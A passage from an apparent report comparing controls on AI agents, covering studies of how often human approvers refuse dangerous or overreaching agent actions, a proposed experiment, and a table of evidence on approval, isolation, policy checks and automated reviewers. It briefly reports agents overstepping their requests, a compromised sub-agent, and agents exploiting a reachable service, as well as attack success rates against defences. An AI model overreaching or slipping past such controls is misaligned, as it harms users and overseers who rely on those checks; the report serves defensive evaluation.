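| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | Supervising a simulated day, for $10 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 of 12 | 45.0% with the plain prompt, 75.8% with the ledger | Reviewing requests, as unpaid volunteers |

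The lowest rate comes from the experiment where bad requests were rarest, but rarity can't explain all the differences between studies. Bad requests were more common in Hossain and colleagues' study than in Yan's, yet participants who saw the plain prompt refused fewer of them.

The kind of request matters at least as much. Yan's 34 participants who had to approve or refuse each action faced the same seven cases of overreach. Only 11.8% refused to let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while 79.4% refused a public post saying that the user was travelling. That range within one group is wider than the range between the three experiments. "Bad" also meant different things in different experiments. Anthropic's commands were meant to be clearly dangerous, while a user might reasonably welcome the call to the airport even though she hadn't asked for it.

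The gap between Hossain and colleagues' two screens suggests that wording and presentation also have a large effect. Attention probably differed between the experiments too, because the volunteers had only to review requests, while Anthropic's testers had to interrupt other work to do it.

No experiment put participants' own money or files at risk. Real stakes might make people more careful, but worry alone doesn't seem to. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, found that 68% were very or extremely concerned about leaking secrets, and 73% knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice. Those who knew of one did not report reviewing requests more carefully than those who didn't. This may be because heavy users of agents hear about more incidents and also approve more requests. Among respondents who carefully reviewed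 most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review.

An experiment could separate these causes by giving everyone the same dangerous request at the same point, after 60 earlier prompts, and randomly varying three things:

- **Rarity:** either none or half of the earlier prompts are dangerous, in ways that don't resemble the final one.
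- **Wording:** the prompt gives either a short description or the exact action and where its contents came from.
- **Stakes:** participants either receive fixed pay or lose a bonus if they approve something harmful.

Because everybody has answered the same number of prompts, differences between the rarity groups can't come from the length of the session. Each participant should also receive a harmless request that looks similar, to distinguish groups that are better at spotting danger from groups that refuse everything. The three choices make eight groups of about 120 people, or 960 in total, which is fewer than Anthropic hired. With groups of that size, the experiment would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 15% to 30% between any two groups.

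### The best evidence for each control

The table lists the most useful evidence for each control and the main assumption that a company makes when it relies on that evidence.

| Control | Best evidence | Who produced it | Main untested assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated identity | A broker cut the actions open to a compromised sub-agent from 8,100 to 1.5 on average, in simulation | Dantuluri and Sundi, whose employer sells a related product | The broker works as well with live agents and real services |
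| Policy check on each call | On AgentDojo, 3.8% of attacks succeeded with Progent and none with CaMeL; agents completed 60.8% and 29.9% of tasks without attacks | *SecureClaw*, which presents a competing defence | The rules hold against attackers who study them |
| Just-in-time and task-scoped access | Harmful actions fell from 1,649 to 0 when the same requests met a narrower credential | Hagverdiyev | Somebody can specify correctly what each task needs |
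| Network isolation | Successful attack checks fell from 57.1% to 0.8%, and completed task checks from 90.9% to 66.4% | Zhu and colleagues | The agent can't exploit a service it is allowed to reach, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 |
| Human approval | Testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands | Anthropic, which offers an automated alternative | People protecting their own work behave like the testers |
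| Rules that users write | Users blocked 39.6% of overreach, compared with 59.6% when they approved every action | Yan, without outside sponsorship | People write similar rules when real money and data are at risk |
| Automated reviewer | It missed 11% of clearly dangerous commands in one test and 70.3% of the unauthorized actions it saw in another, built from unclear requests | Anthropic for the lower figure, Ji and colleagues for the higher | The company's own requests resemble those in the more favourable test |
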